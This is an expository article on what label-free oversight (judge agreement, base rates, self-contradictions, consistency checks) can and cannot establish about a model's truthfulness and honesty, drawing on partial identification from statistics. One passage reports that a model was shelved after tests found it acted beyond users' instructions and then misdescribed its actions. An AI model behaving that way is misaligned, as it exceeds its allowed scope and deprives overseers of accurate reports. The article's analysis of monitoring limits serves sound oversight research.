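# What Label-Free Oversight Can and Cannot Identify About a Model's Honesty

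## Background: checking a model without an answer key

Label-free oversight is the practice of judging an AI model from its outputs or internal activity without labels, which are trusted verdicts on whether its answers are true. Someone who doesn't know whether two drugs interact and asks a chatbot has no label for its answer, unlike a teacher grading a test with an answer key. Overseers without labels can still put the same question to a second model, ask the first model again in other words, note how confident it sounds, or read its internal activations. Partial identification, a branch of statistics that developed in econometrics, provides tools for working out what such evidence can establish about a model and what it leaves open, no matter how much is collected.

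### Why the labels are missing

Often the task is too hard for whoever has to check it. AI researchers call this problem "scalable oversight", and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of it. The first, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is mostly about how to make good use of limited human oversight. The second, from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, is about how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs.

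It is sometimes possible to check a task without being able to do it. Computer scientists have built proof systems in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier that the result of a hard computation is correct. Where such a system applies, the verifier gets a label with little computation. However, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that the work people want from AI can include steps whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a human judgment or a query to an outside database. One of the paper's examples is a language model that goes through a set of laws and answers yes or no for each. The obvious way to check its answers is to read the laws again.

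The volume of work also limits human oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly when an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) acts faster than a person can review. Mathematical reasoning is comparatively easy to check because each step may have an answer that can be verified immediately, but open-ended agent work often has no such labels. *Comprehension Audits* reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to the quantities of code and experiments that automated AI research produces, and no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

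A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 shows why this matters in practice. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited what the company regarded as high levels of deception. Tests had found that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done, according to a summary of the reports in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). A tester with a log of the model's actions can check whether such a description is true, but a customer who has handed over the work mostly has to rely on the description. Deception is also a stronger charge than inaccuracy because it implies that the model had the facts and reported something else.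 To support that charge, a tester needs to know what the model believed as well as what it did.

### Truthfulness, calibration and honesty

People mix up three properties here, but we can distinguish them by asking a model whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. It isn't, though many people think it is.

Suppose the first model came to believe the myth in training and answers yes. The answer is false, so it counts against the model's **truthfulness**, the share of its answers that are true. It doesn't count against the model's **honesty**, the match between what a model asserts and what it believes, because the model believes the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a human example, in which a man whose paranoia convinces him that there has been a bribe makes an honest call that isn't truthful.

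A second model has the astronomy right, but the user is writing a travel brochure and plainly wants a yes. It answers yes. This answer is false and dishonest, and it is word for word the answer that the first model gave. (The reverse can happen too. A model that believes the myth and says no, for whatever reason, has told the truth dishonestly.)

**Calibration** is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its claims that turn out true at that confidence, so measuring it takes more than one answer. Suppose a third model answers 100 questions like this one, says each time that it is 90% sure, and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it had said "60%" each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but no more of its answers would have been true. The gap also doesn't show whether the model is honest. It could honestly be 90% sure and mistaken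 about its own reliability, or it could privately put the chance at 60% and be exaggerating.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) expresses these distinctions in terms of the model's statement S, its belief B and the truth T. Honesty compares S with B, and what the paper calls accuracy compares B with T. Truthfulness, in the sense used here, compares S with T. The paper argues that many tests advertised as measuring honesty actually measure accuracy, so a model seems more honest merely because it knows more. Its results from early 2025 suggest that this problem matters in practice. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure to lie tended to fall (−0.60). Ranking those models by accuracy would therefore have come closer to reversing their honesty ranking than to reproducing it. Those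 models are now old, and the correlations may well have changed.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) describes a dispute among researchers over whether to hold AI systems to truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues (2021) argued for truthfulness, on the grounds that a system required only to say what it believes has an incentive to shift its beliefs toward whatever it would benefit from saying, and may also be careless with the facts. Laskowski (2025) defended honesty. The choice matters to an overseer because judging truthfulness requires evidence about the world, while judging honesty also requires evidence about the model.

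The definition of honesty as saying what one believes is narrow. Nejati-Mehr and her coauthors reject it as too thin, using an example from Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and she believes it, but she also had a date with him last night, so it is hard to call her reply honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related problem for oversight that a procedure can reach the correct verdict while the framing of true evidence steers how the overseer interprets it. The narrow definition misses both problems, but one can at least say what would count as measuring honesty in this sense. If label-free evidence cannot settle whether a model has this narrow property, it will hardly settle whether the model has a richer one that includes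 it.

Even the narrow property assumes that the model has a belief to compare with its words. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. When a model is uncertain, the honest answer also depends on how it interprets the question. A model that puts 60% on yes can honestly answer "yes" if it thinks it is being asked for its best guess, but the honest answer is "60%" if it thinks it is being asked for its credence.

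### Partial identification

Charles Manski started the systematic study of partial identification in 1989, and Elie Tamer is among the economists who have since developed it. The approach separates two questions. The first is how well a finite sample reveals the distribution it came from. The second, the identification question, is what a researcher would know about the quantity of interest if they knew that distribution perfectly. Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine that quantity.

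Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, opens her survey with Manski's original example. A researcher wants to know the probability that a person who is homeless today has a home six months later. Interviewers talk to a random sample now. Six months on they can find only some of them. Put some invented numbers on it: of 1,000 people, the interviewers find 600, and 240 of those have homes. Then

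P(home) = 0.40 × 0.60 + u × 0.40,

where 0.40 × 0.60 comes from the people found, the last 0.40 is the share not found, and u is the unknown share of *those* people who have homes. The data put no restriction on u. If u is 0 the answer is 24%, and if u is 1 it is 64%.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *quantity sought* is P(home). The *data* are the interviews, and the *assumptions* are what the researcher is willing to accept, here only that the original sample was random. A world in which every missing person has a home and a world in which none does are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they produce the same data. The *identified set* contains all values that fit both the data and the assumptions, here everything from 24% to 64%. These bounds are *sharp* because nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. Bounds of 10% to 70% would also be correct,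 but wider than necessary.

A quantity is *identified* if its identified set is a single value. It is *bounded* if the set excludes some of the values that were possible at the start, and *unidentified* if it excludes none. Molinari writes that identification "is not a binary event", because a quantity can be bounded without being known exactly.

A researcher can always get a single answer by assuming more. If the people the interviewers lost are doing just as well as those they found, then u is 0.40 and the answer is exactly 40%. But nothing in the data could refute this assumption, and it isn't very plausible, since someone who has found a home may be easier to track down. Molinari quotes Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing a model because it gives a definite answer. To heed that warning, a researcher following Manski's program starts with the set of answers the data alone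 allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how far each one shrinks the set.

### One hundred questions and no key

The width of Manski's interval equals the share of people the interviewer did not find. An overseer without labels is like an interviewer who found nobody, so the share is 100% and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and nobody holds the key. There are 2^100 possible keys. One of them agrees with the model everywhere, and under that key the score is 100. Flip every entry of that key and the score is 0. Flip any 37 entries instead and the score is 63. The model's answers are the same throughout, so all the keys are observationally equivalent, and every whole number from 0 to 100 is in the identified set. Truthfulness is unidentified. (The result survives the addition of other models' verdicts on the same answers; a formal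 proof is short.)

About 96% of the possible keys put the score between 40 and 60, but that makes a score near 50 a decent guess only if every key is equally probable. Assuming so amounts to assuming that the model's answers have nothing to do with the truth. A capable model will do far better than 50 on easy questions, and a capable model bent on misleading people could do far worse.

Now suppose the person who wrote the test has lost the key but remembers that exactly 70 of the 100 correct answers are yes. The base rate, the share of claims in a set that are true, is then 70%. The model said yes 40 times and no 60 times.

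Let *a* be the number of its yeses that are correct. The other 70 − *a* questions whose correct answer is yes must be among the 60 where the model said no, and it got those wrong. So it got 60 − (70 − *a*) = *a* − 10 of its noes right, and its score is

*a* + (*a* − 10) = 2*a* − 10.

The value of *a* is at most 40, because the model said yes only 40 times. It is at least 10, because the answer is yes to 70 questions and the model said no to only 60. The score is therefore an even number from 10 to 70, which leaves 31 of the 101 scores that were possible before. Both 10 and 70 are attainable, so the bounds are sharp.

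The model's truthfulness was unidentified before and is now bounded, even though nobody has graded any answers. An overseer who requires a score of at least 80 could reject this model, but one who requires 60 could not yet decide. The bounds also depend on the test writer having remembered the figure of 70 correctly, which the model's answers cannot confirm.

Many other facts would not have ruled out any answer keys. For example, if the model retook the test and gave the same 100 answers, the overseer would learn something about its consistency, but every key that was possible before would still be possible.

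### More answers do not help

When an answer key is available, the usual worry is sampling error. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and those questions were drawn at random from a much larger pool, a standard 95% confidence interval for its truthfulness on the whole pool runs from about 72% to 88%. If 10,000 answers are graded instead and 80% are again correct, the interval shrinks to roughly 79% to 81%.

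Without the key, any score from 0 to 100 is possible on 100 answers, and any score from 0 to 10,000 is possible on 10,000, so collecting more answers does not rule out any score. Similarly, in the lost-key example, if the base rate stays at 70% and the model keeps saying yes 40% of the time, the bounds on its accuracy stay at 10% and 70% however many questions it answers. Molinari writes that identification problems do not improve unless somebody collects "a different and better type of data", such as data with fewer missing values.

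Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this as a theorem about confidence intervals in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They study an analyst who uses only language models' verdicts to estimate what fraction of items in a collection have some property, such as what fraction of a model's answers are true. If the analyst assumes nothing that links verdicts to truth, any interval procedure with valid 95% coverage must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, whatever the sample size. They show that outside information about how often the verdicts are right can narrow the range.

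Large unlabeled datasets can be a little misleading. If two models agree on 83.4% of 10,000 questions, the standard error is under half a percentage point, but the figure is a precise estimate only of how often the models agree and doesn't measure how often either is correct.

### What an overseer has instead

Agreement is the most familiar kind of label-free evidence. An overseer can collect verdicts from several judges, which are models that assess claims or other models' answers, and see whether they agree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a judge of the same size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger one, though establishing this required MMLU's answer key. Other evidence includes stated confidence and contradictions, particularly on complement pairs, which are pairs of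 claims of which exactly one is true. An overseer can infer more by assuming conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, one judge's errors carry no information about another's. Unsupervised elicitation methods try to draw out what a model knows without labels. They may use a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations), search for a coherent set of labels, or reward answers that help predict other answers. An overseer who can get a few trusted labels can combine them with any of these methods.

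## What agreement and disagreement show about truthfulness

An overseer without an answer key can ask other models to grade a model's answers. Suppose five of these judges each label the same 1,000 answers true or false. The overseer now has 5,000 verdicts and wants to know what share of the answers is true.

Chen and colleagues denote this share by θ, the model's truthfulness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same setup for one model grading another, where the unknown share is the graded model's accuracy.

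### Verdicts that fit any score

Let *u* stand for a pattern of verdicts on one answer, such as "judge 1 says true, judge 2 says false". Let *p*(*u*) be how often that pattern occurs overall, *q*₁(*u*) how often it occurs among the true answers, and *q*₀(*u*) how often it occurs among the false ones. Then

*p*(*u*) = θ *q*₁(*u*) + (1 − θ) *q*₀(*u*).

The overseer observes only *p*. For any θ from 0 to 1, setting *q*₁ and *q*₀ both equal to *p* makes the right-hand side θ*p* + (1 − θ)*p*, which is *p*. The equation therefore holds for every θ, so truthfulness is unidentified.

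Suppose two judges both say "true" for 70% of the answers, both say "false" for 20%, and split on 10%, and that their verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If 90% of the answers are true, the 70% consists of 63 percentage points from true answers and 7 from false ones. If only 10% are true, those two figures are reversed, but the overseer still sees 70%.

The judges in this example agree 90% of the time while knowing nothing. This could happen if both of them respond to something other than truth, such as a confident tone. Adding judges doesn't help, because *u* can just as well be a pattern of a hundred verdicts, and neither does asking each judge several times. The proof allows any relationship at all between the judges' errors. Chen and colleagues insist on this because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. (Older methods get an exact estimate by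 assuming that the errors are independent.)

Capable judges are probably not this useless, but the overseer still needs an assumption that rules out useless judges. Assuming that true answers draw at least as many "true" votes as false answers do is not enough, because it allows the numbers to be equal, as they are with useless judges. Every θ therefore remains possible. The same is true under the stronger-sounding assumption that each extra "true" vote makes an answer no less likely to be true.

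Replacing "at least as many" with "more" hardly helps either, because the gap could be tiny. The overseer has to assume a minimum size for it. Suppose one judge looks at each answer five times and gives it four "true" votes on average. If the overseer assumes that true answers average at least 4.5 votes and false answers at most 3.5, a formula in the paper gives a range of 33% to 89% for truthfulness. If the overseer assumes only averages of at least 4.1 and at most 3.9, the range is 9% to 98%. Chen and colleagues recommend using such assumptions only to see how much conclusions depend on them, unless there is independent support for the numbers. Their main remedy is to measure the judges' accuracy on labeled examples.

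### Why the confidence interval stays wide

The same argument explains why valid confidence intervals built from verdicts alone are so wide. A 95% confidence procedure must include the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. If the analyst doesn't rule out judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the same verdicts could come from a model whose truthfulness is 0.1, 0.5 or any other value from 0 to 1. Because the procedure uses only the verdicts, it must include each of these values at least 95% of the time. Integrating over all of them gives an expected length of at least 0.95 for the reported set.

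The figure is 0.95 rather than 1 because a valid procedure is allowed to be wrong one time in twenty. For example, a procedure that ignores the verdicts and reports the whole range from 0 to 1 nineteen times out of twenty, and an empty set the other time, is valid and has an expected length of 0.95. No valid procedure that uses the verdicts can guarantee a shorter expected length.

### Labels for the wrong questions

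An overseer often has labels, but for other questions. For example, a developer may have carefully graded a model on last year's questions and now want to know how it does on this year's, which nobody has graded. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who knows everything about the old setting, including how often each correct answer goes with each question, and who also knows how often each question comes up in the new setting. Even then, the developer can identify an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new questions only if their assumptions also determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each of those questions.

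The proof constructs a model whose accuracy the developer cannot work out. Suppose the developer's information is consistent with two possibilities, A and B, which differ in how likely "yes" is to be correct on some questions. The model answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely to be correct under A than under B, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. This makes the model less accurate under A than under B, and the developer cannot tell which one holds. Working out the accuracy of an arbitrary model is therefore as hard as working out the best possible answers.

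Suppose a program diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs. At the clinic where its developers tested it, half the patients had flu. Of those with flu, 90% coughed, and so did 30% of the others, so the program was right 80% of the time. At a second clinic, 84% of patients cough and nobody has lab results. There may be an outbreak, with flu producing coughs at the same rates as before, which statisticians call label shift. In that case, 90% of the patients have flu and the program is right 88% of the time. Or the clinic might just attract people with coughs, and a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as at the first clinic, which is called covariate shift. In that case, the program is right 77% of the time. The number of patients who cough is consistent with both explanations.

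Some estimates can still be good in practice. Garg and colleagues also built an estimator based on a model's confidence, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across image and text benchmarks. But their theorem implies that it must fail on some shifts, and it made large errors on datasets with new subpopulations.

### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Take two judges and a list of yes/no claims. Where the judges differ, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Let *d* be the share of claims on which they differ and *c* the share on which both are right. Their average accuracy is *c* + *d*/2, and *c* can be anything from 0 to 1 − *d*, so

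*d*/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ 1 − *d*/2.

*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves the identity behind these bounds, which is that the share of claims both judges get wrong equals their average error minus half their disagreement. Of these three quantities, only the disagreement can be measured without labels.

If two judges never disagree, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If they disagree on 20% of claims, it is between 10% and 90%. If they disagree on every claim, it is exactly 50%. Total disagreement is the only case in which two judges' average accuracy can be determined from their verdicts alone.

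The bounds apply to the average, and either judge alone could still have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. But an overseer who requires 95% accuracy from every judge and sees two of them differ on 20% of claims knows that at least one is less than 95% accurate. The same reasoning applies to a model and its judge, because giving an answer amounts to judging it true. If the judge rejects 30% of a model's answers, the average of the model's truthfulness and the judge's accuracy is between 15% and 85%.

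In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024), three language models judged whether another model, PaLM 2, had solved each of 281 arithmetic problems. Two of the judges, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, disagreed on 209 of the answers, so their average accuracy had to be between 37% and 63%. According to the answer key, it was 54%. Agreement can be weak evidence of correctness. All three judges called the same 33 answers correct, but 15 of those were wrong. These models are old, and newer ones would presumably grade arithmetic much better, but disagreement limits average accuracy in the same way for judges of any quality.

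Disagreements also determine which of two models is more accurate, because where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers that differ on three of ten items. One classifier marks all three "true" and the other marks them all "false". Labels show that one of the three is true, so the second classifier gets one more item right. The classifiers agree on the other seven items, marking three "true" and four "false".

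Suppose the overseer also knows that exactly four of the ten items are true. The three remaining true items could all be among those that both classifiers called false, in which case the classifiers got 2 and 3 items right. Or they could be the three that both called true, in which case the classifiers got 8 and 9 right. The lead is one item in both cases, but each classifier gets six more items right in the second.

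Even which classifier leads depends on using accuracy as the score. F1, another common score, combines the share of true items that a classifier catches with the share of its "true" verdicts that are right. On F1, the first classifier scores higher than the second in the low-scoring case (0.20 to 0) but lower in the high-scoring case (0.80 to 0.86).

### More than two options

With more than two answer options, the lower bound fails because two judges who disagree can both be wrong. If they disagree on every question, both could score zero. The upper bound still holds, since at most one of two different answers can be correct, so the average accuracy lies between 0 and 1 − *d*/2.

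Extra answer options make agreement more convincing only if wrong answers are scattered, so that two models that are both wrong seldom choose the same one. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) calculates how much scatter is needed when a model answers several rewordings of one question. If no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/*L* of the wrong responses, then any answer that makes up more than 1/*L* of all responses must be correct. For example, agreement above a third is enough if *L* is 3. But if every error comes from the same misreading, *L* is 1 and no amount of agreement is enough. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was only 1.33 to 1.50 depending on the model, which puts the threshold at two-thirds to three-quarters. Estimating *L* requires an answer key, though not necessarily for the questions the overseer cares about.

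Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often produced a wrong one. Choosing judges from rival companies may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated across providers as within them.

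### Counting the possible results

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this sort of reasoning into a general procedure for listing every possible result of a test and ruling out the ones that the responses contradict.

His example is a test with ten questions, each with the answer *a* or *b*. A result consists of three numbers: how many questions have the answer *a*, how many of those the model got right, and how many of the *b* questions it got right. There are 286 possible results. Suppose the model answered *a* four times and *b* six times. It cannot have got more than four *a* questions right or more than six *b* questions right, which leaves 210 possible results.

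Each result must also match the number of times the model gave each answer. For example, the result "seven *a* questions, three of them right, and one *b* question right" is impossible. The model answered *b* six times, so if it was right only once, the correct answer to the other five questions was *a*. It could then have got only two of the seven *a* questions right, not three. Removing every result that fails this check leaves 35 of the original 286.

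The procedure has ruled out many of the ways a model could reach a given score, but the 35 remaining possibilities still include every total score from 0 to 10. The model can still have any number of right *a* answers from 0 to 4 along with any number of right *b* answers from 0 to 6, and each combination fits exactly one number of *a* questions.

### An alarm for judges

The procedure is more useful when an overseer compares two judges and sets a separate standard for each kind of item. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues require a judge to be right about more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. The example below applies this standard to the judges of PaLM 2.

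Mistral Large called only 27 of the 281 answers incorrect. If it caught more than half of the incorrect answers, there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo called only 47 answers correct. If it recognized more than half of the correct answers, there were fewer than 94 of them, and so more than 187 incorrect answers. These bounds contradict each other, so at least one of the judges fails the standard. In fact both failed, since Mistral Large caught 11% of the incorrect answers and GPT-4 Turbo recognized 48% of the correct ones. The third judge, Claude Haiku, called 146 answers incorrect, which doesn't conflict with either of the other counts.

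Corrada-Emmanuel later applied the alarm to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge sees two models' responses and picks A, B or a tie. The two graders were GPT-4, which chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times, and a panel of the benchmark's authors, which chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. For each of the 351 ways the 25 correct answers could divide among the three options, the alarm checks whether both graders could meet the standard on every option.

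Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any standard above 46%, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses a standard of 50% for the same comparisons. Both figures are too low. If the answer key contained 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, each grader could have got at least two-thirds of each kind right. The alarm is certain to go off only if the standard is more than two-thirds. Under such a standard, GPT-4's four A verdicts allow at most five A's in the key, its three tie verdicts allow at most four ties, and the panel's ten B verdicts allow at most 14 B's. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so no possible key would let every grader meet the standard.

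The alarm never goes off when every judge meets the standard, which is a real advantage over methods that estimate accuracy. It has several limits, most of which Corrada-Emmanuel points out himself:

- It cannot tell which judge is failing.
- It stays silent when judges share a mistake.
- It can badly understate the problem. Human experts had also voted on the 25 comparisons, and GPT-4 matched them on only about 14% of the pairs they called ties.
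- It takes for granted that there is a right answer. Human experts on MT-Bench agree with one another about 80% of the time, so an alarm could also mean that no satisfactory key exists.

In this form, the alarm also uses only each judge's totals, so two judges with identical totals would never set it off, even if they gave opposite verdicts on every item. Comparing their verdicts item by item would reveal the conflict.

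### What a known base rate adds

An overseer who knows the base rate can bound a single model's accuracy. The lost answer key example, where 70% of the correct answers were yes and the model said yes to 40% of the questions, is one case of a general formula for these bounds.

Let *b* be the share of claims that are true and *q* the share that the model calls true. Let *a* be the share that are true and that the model also calls true. The model is right about these, and it is also right about the claims that are false and that it calls false, which make up 1 − *b* − *q* + *a*. Its accuracy is therefore

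1 − *b* − *q* + 2*a*.

The overlap *a* cannot be larger than *b* or *q*, and it cannot be smaller than 0 or *b* + *q* − 1. (Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.) Putting the extremes into the formula gives

|*b* + *q* − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |*b* − *q*|.

Suppose 30% of claims are true and the model calls 70% of all the claims true. Its accuracy is then between 0 and 60%. It can't be higher because at least 40% of the claims must be false ones that the model called true.

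Suppose that 90% of claims are true and the model calls 80% true. Its accuracy is then between 70% and 90%. The 70% minimum should not reassure us, because it holds even if the model's answers are unrelated to the truth or chosen to make its score as low as possible. Of every 100 claims, the model calls 80 true, and at most 10 of those can be false, so it must be right about at least 70.

The table compares the bounds with the expected score of a model that randomly labels the same share of claims as true. For the two judges of PaLM 2, the claims have the form "this answer is correct".

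| Case | *b* | *q* | Bounds on accuracy | Random verdicts | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.42 | |
| Invented | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.74 | |
| Invented | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | |
| Mistral Large | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The random score always falls within the bounds, because random verdicts could also fit the data. A base rate can therefore prove that a model is inaccurate, as it does for Mistral Large, but not that a model does better than guessing. It is also useless when half the claims are true and the model calls half of them true. This is a problem because test writers often make half the claims true.

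A rough base rate can be enough to bound a judge's accuracy. An overseer who knew that PaLM 2 got no more than 30% of the problems right could conclude that Mistral Large was at most 40% accurate as a judge. But when one model grades another, the base rate is the graded model's truthfulness, which is what the overseer wanted to find out. The inequality also bounds that truthfulness, which cannot differ from the share of answers the judge approves by more than the judge's error rate. Claude Haiku approved 48% of PaLM 2's answers. If it had been 90% accurate, PaLM 2's truthfulness would have been between 38% and 58%. According to the answer key, Claude Haiku was about 60% accurate and PaLM 2's truthfulness was 16%.

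## What a model's contradictions show about its errors

A model can disagree with itself as well as with other models. Suppose an overseer asks a model whether 61 is larger than 72 and later, in a fresh conversation, whether 61 is smaller than 72. Exactly one of these claims is true, so they form a complement pair. If the model says yes to both or no to both, exactly one of its answers is wrong, and the overseer can tell this without doing any arithmetic.

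If the model says yes to one claim and no to the other, its answers are either both right or both wrong. The bounds for two disagreeing judges therefore apply, with two versions of a question in place of two judges. A model that contradicts itself on 12 of 100 pairs has given at least 12 wrong answers and at least 12 right ones out of 200, so its accuracy is between 6% and 94%. If it never contradicts itself, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

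So a contradiction proves that there is an error, but consistency doesn't prove that any particular answer is right. Corrada-Emmanuel compares logical consistency to error-detecting codes, which catch only some errors. The simplest such code adds one bit to record whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. The record no longer matches if one bit flips, but it still matches if two do. Similarly, two wrong answers on a complement pair are consistent with each other, so a consistency check misses them.

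### Paraphrases, negations and chains

Other sets of related questions work similarly. Two paraphrases of a yes/no question have the same answer, so a model that answers them differently gets exactly one wrong. A longer series of questions can reveal more. Suppose an overseer asks whether a bridge opened before 1900, before 1920 and before 1940. If the correct answer is yes for one date, it is also yes for every later date, which leaves four possible answer keys: no-no-no, no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes. A model that answers yes-no-yes differs from each key in one or two places, so it made one or two errors.

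A model that answers no-no-yes has not contradicted itself, but it could have made zero, one or two errors. At least one of its answers must be right, because no possible answer key reverses all three. But each answer is wrong under at least one possible key, so the overseer can't rely on any particular one.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong, or why. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then repeated them with a "not" added. When its first answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. In these cases the second answer was the wrong one, but an overseer who saw "Madrid" twice would know only that one of the two was wrong, and might suspect that the model was unsure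 of the capital. The six open models in the study repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the first answer, so their errors came from mishandling the word "not" rather than from uncertainty about the fact.

Contradictions can reveal errors that an ordinary test misses. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right. But GPT-5.4 answered reformulations consistently in only 86.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 60.3%. Switching a sentence to the passive voice caused few problems, while changing a question's logical form caused many more.

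### Checking a model that is better than its overseer

Researchers had long used consistency checks where labels were expensive. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using them for models whose answers no human can grade. The overseer needs a rule for how the correct answers to related questions must fit together. If the model's answers break that rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if the model is far more capable than the overseer.

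Fluri and colleagues' main example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. A grandmaster can't reliably correct its evaluation of a position, but a beginner knows that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). For about 180 of the positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance.

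A search that finds no contradictions may have missed them. An algorithm that searched for boards on which Leela was inconsistent found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Failures also fell only gradually as Leela got stronger, by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 when it used eight times as much computation per position.

A contradiction proves that a model has made an error only if the rule it breaks is correct. The symmetry of a chessboard is beyond dispute, but other rules are less certain. Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. Calling this an error assumes that a worse record should never help a suspect, which is reasonable but isn't a law of logic. Paraphrases carry a similar risk, because a small change in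 meaning could justify a different answer.

### Errors that never vary

Another common check is to ask a model the same question many times and distrust answers that vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this check misses. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more.

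They then tested a detector that flags a question when the model's answers to it vary in meaning. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 82% to 92% of the time when the error was inconsistent, but 36% to 54% of the time when it was self-consistent. Guessing would give 50%. These models are old, but the reason for the failure isn't specific to them, since the detector relies on variation, which self-consistent errors lack.

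A second model can expose some of these errors, but not the ones it shares. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### A minimum for shared error

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how to calculate a lower bound on shared error without labels. It defines **false agreement** as two models accepting the same false claim, and measures it as a fraction of all false claims.

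A model asked about the claims "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" can accept the false one in two ways. It can accept both claims (a double acceptance), or it can accept the false claim and reject the true one (a flip). An overseer without labels can detect a double acceptance but can't tell a flip from a correct pair of answers, because both have one yes and one no.

If two models each accept both claims in a contradictory pair, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs where this happens is the **consistency floor**, and false agreement can't be lower than that.

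In the paper's example, two models judge 100 complement pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of those, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. The other 4 shared errors involve flips, and the overseer can't tell them from agreement on the truth.

### Why the bounds are sharp

The paper also proves that verdicts alone can't support a higher floor, and gives the corresponding upper bound. To see how the proof works, suppose the 100 pairs divide as follows:

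- On 6 pairs, both models accept both claims. Each of these is a false agreement, whichever claim is false.
- On 84 pairs, there is exactly one claim that both models accept. This is a false agreement if that claim is false, and not if it is true.
- On 10 pairs, there is no claim that both models accept, so there can't be a false agreement.

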